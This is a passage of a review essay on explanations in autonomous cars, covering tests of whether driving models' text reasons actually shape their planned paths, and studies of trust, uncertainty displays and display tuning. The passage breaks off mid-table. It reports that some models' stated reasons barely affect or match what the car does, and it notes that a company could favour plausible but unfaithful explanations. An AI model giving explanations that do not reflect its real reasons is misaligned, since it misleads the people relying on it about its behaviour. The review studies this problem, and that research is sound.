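Manalu and colleagues tested that on four finished models. In one type of edit, a language model rewrote the decision, so that a nudge to the left around a truck became a nudge to the right. The researchers then measured how far the planned path moved, averaged over its points. Any rewording can disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the shift produced by a harmless paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras to give the size of the shift a point of comparison.

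| Model | Decision rewritten | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked | Path went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m | Too few scenes |

The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than reversing its meaning did, as if the planner needed some text in that position but made little use of the content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, but rewriting the decision moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

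That is a harsh standard, however, because changing one sentence should matter less than blinding the model. Even a model that fully followed a change from a left nudge to a right nudge might change its path by only a metre or so. It is hard to explain ORION's figures this way, but Alpamayo-1.5's are compatible with the text having a modest but real influence.

The last column measures whether the unedited text describes what the car is about to do. AutoVLA's text usually did, although it had little influence on the path. For the two Alpamayo models, the match was no better than chance. The measurement may account for part of this, because it uses the side on which the path ends. A car can steer around a truck and return to its line before the path ends, or a bend in the road can carry it the other way.

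Manalu and colleagues also erased the objects the models had named from the images, in 425 cases across three models. The new text consistently dropped the missing object, but the new path didn't always follow the new text. They give examples of this mismatch but don't report how often it occurred. Erasing the objects took several image models and manual checks, so a car could hardly do it in traffic. Deleting an entry from a modular planner's list is far easier.

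The version of Alpamayo-R1 in these tests was trained without the reinforcement learning behind NVIDIA's 37% figure. Alpamayo-1.5, which did have that training, responded more evenly to changes in meaning, so the training may well strengthen the link between text and path.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify causes. In 7,285 questions, models had to distinguish objects that affect the car now from those that might soon affect it and those that are merely visible. The best of 13 models, a general-purpose one, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing. Alpamayo-1.5, which NVIDIA built on a model from the same family as the top model, scored 36.9%. Some scores below chance may reflect answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors.

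Accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the car's path (r = −0.1), so a model can evidently drive well in these tests and explain badly, or the reverse. Chembu and colleagues also swapped in contradictory reasons, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. They did this in only one scene, so Manalu and colleagues' average over hundreds of scenes deserves more weight.

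These are all research models. The tests require control over a model's inputs and text, which outsiders don't have for Waymo's or Tesla's software. Waymo's "yielding to pedestrians" message may fully reflect why the car acted as it did, but riders have to trust the company on that.

### How people react to wrong explanations

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with 232 people in the United States. Each person rated three versions of nine short simulated drives, with an explanation shown on the dashboard and read aloud by a voice. The car drove identically and correctly in all three versions. When it braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation gave that reason, while the second version gave a cyclist as the reason. The third version got both the action and the reason wrong, with the car announcing that it was merging right because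 of a cyclist.

| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences were highly significant. After adjusting for the person and the scenario, Kaufman and colleagues estimated that a wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by 1.46 points, and that errors in both parts lowered it by 2.29. This surprised them, because the driving had not changed. But the participants' reaction makes sense if the same software drives the car and explains the driving, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make worse mistakes elsewhere. If the explanation comes from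 a separate language model, it is much weaker evidence about the driving.

Confidence was also 0.45 points lower when the car wrongly announced a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash than when it made a harmless wrong announcement.

Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study also rated each scenario for harm and driving difficulty. When they perceived more harm, they were less comfortable (an estimated effect of −0.43) and less willing to rely on the car (−0.74 on a ten-point scale). When they perceived more difficulty, they were more willing to rely on it (+0.60), perhaps because they doubted that they could do better themselves. When only the reason was wrong, comfort fell more in scenarios rated more difficult and, oddly, less in those rated more harmful. The two ratings were strongly correlated (r = 0.69), so their separate effects are uncertain.

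The participants were young, averaging 23.6 years old, and they saw right and wrong explanations of the same clips, which probably made errors easier to spot than on a real ride. They could also check each explanation against what they saw. "Waiting for cyclist" would match the view even if the van were the real cause, so people would presumably rate it about as highly as a faithful explanation. A company that chose its explanations by passenger ratings would therefore have an incentive to make them plausible, whether or not they were faithful.

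### Specific or vague?

Passengers can't object to a detail they never hear, so *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether vague explanations help when the car's perception is faulty. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four to six minutes each, with spoken explanations. One ride had vague explanations, which called every vehicle a "vehicle", pedestrians "road users", and a traffic light a "traffic sign", without stating its colour. The other two rides had specific explanations, of which 1 in 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 in 24 were wrong on the other. None of the errors affected the driving.

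On a seven-point scale, anxiety averaged 2.81 with vague explanations and 2.79 with specific ones that were nearly all correct. It rose to 3.93 when half of the specific explanations were wrong, significantly higher than on the other two rides. Perceived safety fell from 4.93 to 3.86 as errors became frequent. The urge to take over was significantly stronger with frequent errors (3.87) than with vague explanations (2.79), but it did not differ reliably between the two rides with specific explanations. These effects are fairly small. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 to 1 and can be calculated from the published test results, is about 0.17 for anxiety and 0.10 for perceived safety.

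Omeiza and colleagues call this a transparency paradox, because more openness can make passengers more anxious. They also write in their summary that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but the average score was only 0.04 points lower than for the mostly correct specific explanations, and the difference was not significant. In the experiment, specific explanations did not measurably increase anxiety when they were nearly always right.

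There is a reasonable case for vague explanations in a robotaxi. The passenger can't correct the software, and mislabelling a van as a car makes no difference to the ride, so worrying about such mistakes does the passenger no good. One participant felt calmer because general words like "vehicle" were correct and made the car seem to understand its surroundings better.

That comment is also an argument against vague wording, which can keep people just as calm however many errors it hides. A Level 2 driver who sees the car repeatedly confuse pedestrians and cyclists learns something about when to be ready to take over. Even a passenger can reasonably worry about a car that gets half its explanations wrong. The researchers had made sure the errors were harmless, but nobody would have that guarantee on a real road. Vague wording can also hide the one detail that matters. Another participant wanted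 to hear whether the light was red or green, and a passenger told only "traffic sign" could not tell if the software had misread it.

A sensible compromise would be to use specific words when the distinction affects what the car should do, and general words otherwise. "Vehicle ahead" describes both a van and a car, and the autonomous car has to stop for either. The display should always state the colour of a traffic light. Neither experiment tested such a rule, and it would not help a driver who needs to know how reliable the software is.

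Kaufman and colleagues suggest another remedy, a separate indicator to reassure riders that the car can still drive properly when its explanation is wrong. They concede that this could mislead riders if the explanation and driving systems are connected. If both depend on the same detections, a wrong explanation is a real warning sign, and the indicator would encourage riders to ignore it.

Specific wording also lets engineers check the explanation. If the message gives a cyclist as the reason for stopping, they can remove her from the scene and run the software again to see whether the car still stops. They can't do this with a message like "stopping for safety" because it doesn't identify anything to remove.

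## Do visual explanations lead people to trust the car the right amount?

Visual explanations should help people match their trust to the car's reliability in the current situation. This match is called trust calibration, and it is much harder to measure than trust itself. Most experiments on visual explanations instead ask people how much they trust the car and count a higher score as a success. But if the software often misses pedestrians, a display that persuades a supervising driver to trust it makes the street more dangerous.

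### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a driver supervises a car through 100 traffic scenes. The car handles 90 of them and would fail in the other 10. In each scene the driver either relies on the car or takes over. Comparable drivers do the test with no display, a display designed to reassure them, or a display that shows when the software is unsure.

| | Relied on the car when it would succeed | Relied on it when it would fail | Gap | Relied on it overall |
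|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 72 of 90 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 20 points | 78 of 100 |
| Reassuring display | 86 of 90 (96%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 points | 95 of 100 |
| Display that signals doubt | 81 of 90 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 70 points | 83 of 100 |

The gap is the reliance rate when the car is going to succeed minus the rate when it is going to fail. Ideal drivers would always rely on the car in the first case and never in the second, so their gap would be 100 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean that drivers relied on the car equally often in both cases, and the gap with the reassuring display is close to zero.

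Average trust doesn't show how well drivers catch the car's failures. If stated trust roughly follows overall reliance, the reassuring display scores clearly highest. The doubt display scores only slightly higher than no display, yet it is the only condition in which drivers catch most of the failures.

Comparing average reliance with the car's reliability doesn't solve the problem. The car succeeds in 90% of scenes, and 95% is closer to that than 83%, so the reassuring display would still score better. A driver who relied on the car in a random 90% of scenes would match its reliability exactly.

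Even counting correct decisions can mislead, because it treats a missed failure and a needless takeover as equally bad. Drivers decide correctly in 76 scenes with no display, 87 with the reassuring display and 89 with the doubt display. The reassuring display scores well because failures are rare. With it, drivers make 14 fewer needless takeovers than with no display but miss 3 more failures. That makes it worse than no display if a missed failure is more than about five times as bad as a needless takeover, and on a public road it almost certainly is.

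Lee and See's 2004 review calls what this gap measures "resolution". *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) defines it as how well a person's trust distinguishes between different levels of capability. An experiment can measure resolution through behaviour only if the car sometimes fails, the researchers know when, and they record what people do each time. In most experiments on explanations the car never fails, so there is no second rate from which to calculate the gap.

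### What the car is doing, or why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that later researchers often cite, though it used spoken explanations rather than visual ones. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They steered and controlled the speed, but the car braked on its own for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Some heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both in one sentence, and the rest heard no explanation.

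The trust index measured how well the adjectives "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. It averaged 24.32, apparently out of 40, among participants who heard a reason and 21.35 among those who did not. The difference was significant, but the index measures trust only loosely, since a car can be dominant without being trustworthy.

Participants who heard only "Car is braking" strayed over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the full sentence. Koo and colleagues suspect that hearing only what the car was doing made drivers feel that the car was in charge, even of the steering. That is possible, but chance is also a fairly good explanation, because this was the only one of their six measures of safe driving, which included collisions and speeding, that differed significantly.

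The researchers also report that the full sentence made people feel worst, although it was associated with the best driving. The published figures seem to contradict this. Higher scores are supposed to mean a better mood, but the full sentence scored 15.57 and the conditions without "Car is braking" scored 11.75. If the researchers' description is right and the scale is printed backwards, drivers did best with the message they liked least, which would be a good reason not to choose explanations by popularity.

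The experiment measured participants' attitudes and driving, but not whether they trusted the car the right amount. The car braked for real hazards, so they never faced a situation where they should have overridden it.

### A miniature world and a chauffeur

*Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 30 people sat in a Volkswagen in a garage and watched films of city driving on the wall ahead. Every participant saw three versions of a head-up display, each during a seven-minute film. One version showed a miniature world, a simple three-dimensional model of the road with symbols for nearby objects, traffic lights and dangers. Another showed an animated chauffeur who turned to look at the same things. The baseline showed only the turn indicators.

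Right after each ride, trust averaged 2.9 for the miniature world, 2.7 for the chauffeur and 2.4 for the indicators on a scale from 0 to 4, but these differences were not statistically significant. When participants rated the three displays side by side at the end, they trusted the miniature world most, and every difference in trust was significant.

Haeuslschmid and colleagues think that people had been able to reflect and compare by the time they rated the displays side by side. Another possibility is that a side-by-side rating makes it obvious which display is meant to be the clever one. The ratings after each ride are probably the better guide to what a passenger would feel, because passengers don't normally compare three displays. Perceived safety did differ in those ratings, with 3.0 for the miniature world and 2.4 for the indicators.

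Eighteen of the 30 participants wanted the miniature world in their own car, but two wanted no display, and some said they felt safer without one. Average trust can therefore rise even when some people's trust falls.

This study recorded only what participants said they felt. The researchers drove the "autonomous" car themselves, filmed the drive, and later animated the displays to match the footage, so the displays could not miss a cyclist. Participants also had no way to take over the driving.

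### Pedestrians and critical situations

Mark Colley and colleagues at Ulm University in Germany have run a series of experiments with more detailed displays. In *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Bräuner and colleagues (2020) put 15 people, most of them students, in a virtual-reality car for five-minute rides. Coloured circles marked the pedestrians the car had recognised. In the simpler version, the colour showed only whether the car could confidently predict what a pedestrian would do. The fuller version also showed whether the pedestrian was about to cross or would stay on the pavement.

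Average trust was 3.86 without a display and 5.33 with the fuller version on an augmented-reality windscreen, the only version that scored significantly higher than no display. One participant couldn't tell from the simpler version on a tablet what the pedestrians wanted to do, and people ranked that version slightly below having no display. Tablets also took more mental effort to use than the windscreen, because viewers had to match each dot to a person in the street.

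The simulation took the pedestrians' intentions from their programmed movements, so the display sometimes showed uncertainty but was never wrong. Colley and colleagues used only subjective ratings and recommend repeating the experiment with failures included.

*How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 people, again in virtual reality. On each ride, a child chasing a ball, a blind person and a dog crossed the road unexpectedly. The study compared having no display with four designs: a warning with text on a head-up display, an outline around the child, person or dog with text beside it, a light strip that flashed in the relevant direction, and colours that ranked every object by priority. The text gave the car's action and the reason for it, such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street".

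| Average answer | No display | Range across the four displays |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.80 | 5.41–5.69 |
| Perceived safety | 4.34 | 5.76–6.21 |
| Would leave the car in control (1–7) | 3.25 | 4.65–5.15 |
| Quality of the car's speed control (1–6) | 4.05 | 4.60–5.00 |
| Good intentions of the developers (1–5) | 3.30 | 4.40–4.62 |
| Distance at which the car notices a critical situation | 4.5 m | 7.1–9.5 m |

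All four displays raised trust by about the same amount. The car drove identically on every ride, yet people thought it controlled its speed better when the head-up display or the outline was present. Each display also improved their opinion of the car's developers.

Part of this may be disappointment with the baseline ride. Participants knew the car was supposed to detect and show critical situations, and the researchers then told them one ride would have no display, so that ride may have felt like using a broken product.

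The question about leaving the car in control comes closest to measuring reliance, but it was hypothetical because nobody could take over. The right answer was also always to leave the car in control, so a display that made people do that with every car, good or bad, would have scored just as well.

Some of the Ulm results are less favourable. Colley and colleagues cite their own online study, in which colouring detected objects by semantic segmentation made no significant difference to trust or mental load. Jansen and colleagues report that the colouring did improve people's understanding. They also cite a 2022 study by Colley and others, in which combining pedestrian detection with planned paths sometimes lowered trust and made the car seem less capable.

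These studies showed the output of real neural networks on filmed drives, including flicker and mistakes, whereas the virtual-reality displays were nearly perfect. If that explains the difference, it is encouraging, because it means people trust the car less when a display reveals errors. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in other ways, such as the setting and the graphics.

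### Three days of rides

A single short session cannot show what happens once people get used to a display. Jansen and colleagues showed 50 people in the United States two eight-minute videos a day for three days, one of a morning commute and one of an evening commute through Ulm, Germany. Neural networks coloured the vehicles, pedestrians and signs in the videos and predicted which pedestrians would cross.

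On a five-point scale, trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3. Mental workload and situation awareness did not change significantly.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that repeatedly seeing the uncertainty displayed gave people more realistic expectations. That conclusion goes beyond their data, because no group watched the drives without the graphics. Trust might have risen just as much in people who had watched six uneventful journeys without them. Everyone also saw the videos in the same order, so the later drives may have looked better for reasons unrelated to the display. Trust stayed level over five days in a simulator study by Large and others that did not examine displays of uncertainty. This gives some support to the idea that the graphics mattered, but the two set-ups were too different for a proper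 comparison.

Nobody knows what the right trust score was, so the rise from 3.43 to 3.92 could mean that people who began too sceptical corrected their view, or that people were starting to become complacent.

Ten of the 25 participants who left comments complained about unreliable graphics, and one saw the software label a statue as a person. But these networks processed the videos after they were recorded and had no influence on the driving. It was reasonable for a viewer to trust the car less after seeing the statue mislabeled, even though the error was irrelevant to how the car drove.

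### Displays of uncertainty

Uncertainty displays are the most direct attempt to calibrate trust, since they are meant to lower it at particular moments. Two experiments from 2013 show why average trust is a poor measure of whether these displays work.

Helldin and others used bars to show drivers how uncertain the car was, and this lowered their trust in it. Yet Kunze and colleagues report that drivers with these bars could spend longer looking away from the road and doing other things, and took over from the car faster than drivers without them.

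Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, worried that drivers who believe automation is infallible will misuse it. In their experiment, a symbol showing a schematic, uncertain-looking face raised trust. Drivers who saw it also kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before an impact if nobody brakes or steers. Average trust moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, but drivers responded better in both.

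Kunze and colleagues came closest to measuring trust calibration. Their 34 participants did a visual search task on a tablet during a 20-minute simulated motorway drive in a Level 3 car. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about a kilometre to 91 metres. One group saw an animated heartbeat in the instrument cluster, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened, and the screen flashed red at each increase. The other group had no heartbeat display.

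At several points, the experimenter asked participants to rate their trust in the car as a percentage. Trust fell as visibility fell in the heartbeat group but not in the other group, even though the fog was visible through the windscreen. Perhaps participants in the other group were too busy with the tablet to notice the fog, or didn't realise that it can impair a car's sensors. Either way, the heartbeat seems to have given people information they weren't getting from the road.

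Drivers who saw the heartbeat also paid more attention to the road. It was at its maximum for the last 40 seconds before the car asked them to take over, and in that time they moved about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the tablet to the road ahead. The other group's attention did not change significantly. The car asked drivers to take over because a stopped vehicle was seven seconds ahead. Drivers with the heartbeat had a minimum time to collision of 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds for those without it, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the advantage probably came from knowing more about the scene before the request.

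The heartbeat display also demanded attention and effort. In the period before the request, participants spent about 12% of their viewing time looking at it. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear weather, when the display had nothing to warn them about, and they rated the drive as significantly more effort. Many disliked having to keep checking the display. Kunze and colleagues recommend working on one that people can notice out of the corner of their eye, which might reduce these problems.

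The design does not fully test calibration, for two reasons. The car failed only once, and it announced the failure, so drivers never had to decide for themselves whether it was about to make a mistake. The failure also came when the heartbeat was at its fastest, so any signal that made drivers look up shortly beforehand might have helped them as much, whether or not it reflected the car's reliability. A third group given a heartbeat signal that varied at random would have tested this.

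Simply adding a measure of uncertainty doesn't reliably produce the right amount of trust either. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Peintner and others in which both bars and percentages lowered trust and lengthened interaction times compared with no uncertainty display. It is impossible to say whether the drop in trust was a failure without knowing whether it happened in the right situations.

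### From the laboratory to the road

The samples in these experiments are small. Fifteen or twenty people are enough to detect a large effect, but significant results from samples that small often overstate the effect. Many participants were also young or had a technical background. Haeuslschmid and colleagues describe their participants as probably slightly biased in favour of autonomous driving.

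People who judge a filmed car from a garage or a headset can't be hurt if they trust it wrongly, which may well inflate trust ratings in every condition. The lack of danger could also change how displays compare. Jansen and colleagues report that in a 2020 study by Ha and others, explanations that linked the car's action to a cause produced the most trust when people perceived little risk, but people preferred no explanation when they perceived a high risk. Results from comfortable simulations may therefore be least reliable for frightening moments, when explanations matter most.

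Most participants spent between three minutes and half an hour with each display. Even studies called "long-term" can be short. Jansen and colleagues cite a review of 96 studies of drivers and vehicles in which researchers used the term for as few as two sessions, the number of trips a commuter makes in a day.

The most serious difference is that real cars rarely fail. In the study by Kunze and colleagues, participants had practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres, and knew they might have to intervene. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that one failure in a 20-minute drive is still more than a real system would produce, and that people detect a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer.

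In the invented example, drivers with the doubt display took over in 10% of the scenes that the car would have handled and 80% of those in which it would have failed, or 9 needless takeovers for every 8 useful ones. If the car failed in 10 scenes out of 100,000 instead of 10 out of 100, the same rates would produce 9,999 needless takeovers and 8 useful ones, or about 1,250 needless takeovers for each useful one.

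The gap would still be 70 points if drivers kept behaving this way, but they would learn to ignore the display, as people ignore an alarm that keeps going off for nothing, and the 80% would fall. An uncertainty display for a very reliable car therefore has to be far more selective than one that works well in a laboratory. No experiment described here shows that this is achievable.

It also makes calibration hard to measure on real roads. A robotaxi company could log millions of rides and still have few failures to study. For supervised cars, manufacturers could estimate the gap by recording when drivers take over and simulating what the software would have done. Outsiders would learn little unless manufacturers published the failures along with the successes.

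### Can explanations persuade without informing?

Even if displays raise trust, their content may have little to do with it. People may respond to the mere presence of a reason. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and others asked people in a queue for a photocopier whether someone could go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the only reason given was that the person had to make copies, which everyone in the queue had to do.

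Malin Eiband and others tested something similar with a nutrition recommender in 2019. They gave 30 people a version with no explanations, real ones or empty ones, and found that the empty ones could produce about as much trust as the real ones. The sample was small, and a bad meal suggestion is much less serious than a collision, so the result may not apply to cars.

The car studies show signs of the same effect. The miniature world made people feel safer even though no perception software was behind it. In the study of critical situations, a display improved people's opinion of the car's speed control and of its developers without giving them evidence about either. A driver who gains confidence this way will gain as much in a bad car as in a good one.

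But people may care more about what an explanation says when more is at stake. Langer's empty reason stopped working when the request was to copy 20 pages. Only 24% of people agreed when given that reason, the same as with no reason, while 42% agreed when given a genuine one. Passengers in a car presumably have more to lose than people waiting for a photocopier. In the experiment by Kaufman and others, wrong explanations lowered confidence in a car whose driving had not changed, so participants were paying attention to what the explanations said. Jansen and colleagues also cite a study by Woide and others in which showing detected vehicles built trust only if people could check them against the road, and showing vehicles that did not exist undermined trust.

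These findings show that people will not be persuaded by an explanation they can see is false. The findings don't rule out that people could be persuaded by explanations that are empty, or plausible but impossible to check.

Another reply is that displays bring people's beliefs closer to the truth. In the study of critical situations, the displays came on 17 metres before the hazard. People guessed that the car detected hazards at 4.5 metres with no display and at up to 9.5 metres with one, so the displays reduced the error. But because people underestimated the distance without a display, any display that made the car seem more capable, even an empty one, would have moved their estimates in the right direction. A better test would use a car with poor sensors and see whether the display lowered people's estimates.

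The heartbeat experiment provides the best answer to the sceptic because trust went down as well as up, which reassurance alone can't explain. A display carries useful information about reliability only if it changes when reliability changes, and the gap between the two reliance rates measures this. An empty explanation looks the same before a success and before a failure, so it can raise or lower both rates but can't help the driver tell which is coming. Researchers could check this directly with a placebo, as in medical trials. One group would see the real display, and another would see the same graphics taken from a different drive and made vague enough not to contradict the view outside.

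How much the objection matters depends on who is looking at the screen. For a Level 2 driver, confidence without information is dangerous, because safety depends partly on the driver doubting the car. A robotaxi passenger has little to decide once the car is moving, and if the car is very safe, a calm passenger has a more accurate attitude than a terrified one, even if an empty phrase calmed them. A company could fairly offer that comfort if it also published crash and failure data that justified it. Without such data, people deciding whether to get in can judge the car only by its display, which a company with a less safe car could copy.

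## How much should be shown, and when?

Everything on a display takes some of the viewer's attention, and how much that matters depends on what else the viewer should be doing. A Level 2 driver who spends two seconds reading why the car changed lanes is not watching the road, and at 50 km/h the car covers about 28 metres in that time. A robotaxi passenger can study the same message for as long as they like without making the ride less safe, though it may interrupt a film or an email.

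Showing too little also causes problems. A driver may miss a sign that the software has misread a junction, and a passenger may spend an unexplained stop wondering whether to press the emergency button. The driver therefore needs a display that is readable at a glance, while the passenger needs one that is easy to ignore.

Some items also take more effort to understand than others. In an online experiment with 216 people, Colley and colleagues report that showing the car's planned path raised trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users raised cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires. The planned path is a single line, while predictions can add a mark for everything that moves.

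### All the time, or only when there is risk?

*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested visual explanations with passengers in real vehicles, using mixed reality to combine graphics with the real surroundings. *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025) describes a Wizard-of-Oz platform for such road tests, in which a person secretly does a job that participants think a machine is doing. This lets researchers test AI-generated explanations safely.

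The passengers saw what the car had detected (its perception), what it was focusing on (its attention), or both. Kim and colleagues also varied whether the explanations were always visible or appeared only in risky situations.

Showing what the car detected improved perceived usability, trust, safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, even though it didn't explain why the car behaved as it did. Apollo Go's riders, in contrast, complained about not knowing why the car had braked or stood still. On an uneventful stretch of road, though, there is little to explain, and seeing that the car has detected the van ahead is probably enough.

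Kim and colleagues conclude that an estimate of traffic risk could control when an explanation appears, particularly when passengers have too much information to take in. The software would continuously calculate the probability of danger and switch the display on when that probability passed a threshold.

Risk, however, is an imperfect guide to when people want an explanation. Waiting at a green light for a hidden cyclist is safe, so a low risk estimate could keep the screen blank just when the passenger is most puzzled. The problem is worse for a supervising driver. If the software misses the cyclist, a risk estimate based on the car's own detections stays low, and the display stays off when the driver most needs a warning. *TimelyTale*, by Kim, Hwang and colleagues, provides a dataset for assessing when passengers want an explanation.

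### A minimal display and a full one

In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing people more information makes them more willing to leave the car in control. They ran the study online with 206 licensed drivers aged 20 to 73, using two displays from a workshop in which people had designed their own. One was minimal, similar to a satnav. The other showed all the information the car was processing and what it would do next.

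Participants imagined themselves in the driver's seat in two stories, each told in three computer-generated pictures. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a busy highway. In the other, their car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and a school then came into view from behind some trees. After each picture, they chose what they would do, from letting the car carry on to taking over the driving.

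The amount of information had no significant effect on these choices in either story (p = 0.33 on the highway and 0.59 in the suburb). Based on the published percentages, 39 of 102 people with the full display had taken over after the other car cut in, compared with 37 of 104 with the minimal one.

The display's apparent effect varied with how people felt beforehand, which the totals don't show. Among people who had been relaxed, 34% took over with the full display and 20% with the minimal one. Among those already alert, 33% took over with the full display and 52% with the minimal one. The full display may have alarmed the relaxed drivers and reassured the alert ones, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

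The road situation mattered far more. After the surprise, about 37% of participants had taken over on the highway and 12% in the suburb. Once the school came into view, half of the 24 people who had taken over in the suburb gave back at least some control, compared with about a quarter of the 76 on the highway. The school explained the slowdown, so seeing it may have served the same purpose as a display, although the stories also differed in other ways.

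This experiment is a weak test of overload because people looking at a still picture have time to read everything on it and are in no danger from a real car.

### Tuning a display to each user

Designers usually choose one display for everyone. They could instead adjust it to each person, but there are too many possible designs to try them all. In the three-day study by Colley and colleagues, the seven on/off settings alone allow 128 combinations, before counting changes in size or transparency.

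Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method for finding good settings in few trials. Pascal Jansen, Mark Colley and others applied it to car displays in 2025 under the name OptiCarVis, and the three-day study used the same method. When it starts without any prior design, it works like this:

1. The participant watches a 33-second simulated ride with one combination of settings. The first five combinations are samples from across the range.
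2. The participant rates the display for mental effort, trust, predictability, perceived safety, acceptance and looks.
3. The software fits a statistical model to all the ratings so far. For any untried combination, the model predicts the ratings and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.
4. The software chooses the next combination, favouring ones that should score well and ones it knows little about.
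5. The participant watches the ride again with the new settings, and the software updates its model. This happens ten times after the initial samples.

An invented example shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose a user rates the line for the planned path 3 out of 7 when it is faint, 6 at half strength and 4 at full strength. The model might predict a rating of 6.0 at 55% strength, give or take 0.3, and 5.5 at 75%, give or take 1.5. A simple rule adds the uncertainty to each prediction and picks the setting with the higher total. The totals are 6.3 and 7.0, so the software tries 75% next. If the user rates that only 5, the software updates the model and returns to the middle of the range.

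The best design on one rating may be poor on another; for example, a prettier display may take more effort. The software therefore looks for designs that can't be improved on one rating without getting worse on another, which together are called the Pareto front.

Colley and colleagues compared this version with one that started from experts' designs and one that started from the participant's own design. Other participants saw the average of eight experts' designs, a display they had designed themselves, or no display. After the first day, the researchers randomly split everyone who had a display into two groups. One group kept the same display for the next two days, while the optimiser made one more round of changes each day to the other group's displays.

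Over the three days, the group with continued optimisation rated usefulness at 6.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.93 for the other group. Their reported mental effort fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale, mostly by the second day, and their trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5.

However, the averages include the first day, when both groups were still treated the same. In a fairer comparison, of how the groups changed after that day, they diverged significantly on mental effort, perceived safety, looks, usefulness and satisfaction, but not on trust or predictability. The evidence that continued tuning raises trust is therefore weaker than it appears from the averages.

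The effect is also surprising because one new round a day provides little information for tuning 16 settings. Usefulness ratings fell in the group whose display stayed the same. People may partly have been responding to a fresh design, or to the feeling that their ratings counted. Among the roughly 15 people with complete answers about whether the design felt like their own, those with continued optimisation agreed much more strongly (6.00 against 3.80 out of 7). A third group whose display changed at random would help separate these explanations.

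The optimiser that started without a prior design scored higher than the experts' average on trust, predictability, perceived safety and satisfaction. But people in that condition had watched 15 short rides before rating their final display on the first day, while those with the experts' design had watched none, so familiarity may account for some of the difference. Participants' final designs also remained quite different from one another, which supports tuning, although Colley and colleagues treat this finding as preliminary because some of their records were incomplete.

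A more basic objection is that the optimiser maximises only what people rate. It could switch off an element that a supervising driver needs because the driver sees it as clutter. Colley and colleagues measured no objective outcomes, such as situation awareness or takeover performance, and they warn that changing a layout is risky once a driver is used to it. Tuning therefore seems safer for a passenger's screen than for a driver's.

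### What passengers ask

A car could also wait for questions. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) asked 17 people to watch six 30-second driving videos and then chat with the car. Two videos showed crashes, two showed near-crashes and two were uneventful. A researcher secretly typed the car's answers, using experts' notes on each video.

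The participants asked more than 300 questions.

| What they wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Help or reassurance after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| To learn what such cars can do and how they work | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| To check what had happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| To challenge a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
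| The car's surroundings and condition | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

A display of detected objects would answer only a few of these questions. Participants also asked an average of three or four follow-up questions for each main one, which designers can't anticipate in a fixed message. They had few or no questions about the uneventful drives, so people probably want much less explanation on an ordinary trip than one might infer from the 300 questions.

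The videos came from a study of human drivers, although participants believed the car was autonomous. One person asked why the car prioritized server communication over what was happening outside. The server communication presumably stood in for a human driver's distraction. Passengers in real autonomous vehicles would see different mistakes and might ask different questions.

In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answers improve understanding. They randomly assigned 83 people to four groups, and everyone watched six videos of crashes and near-crashes. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family answered the questions.

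| After each video | Median score on a quiz about the events |
|---|---|
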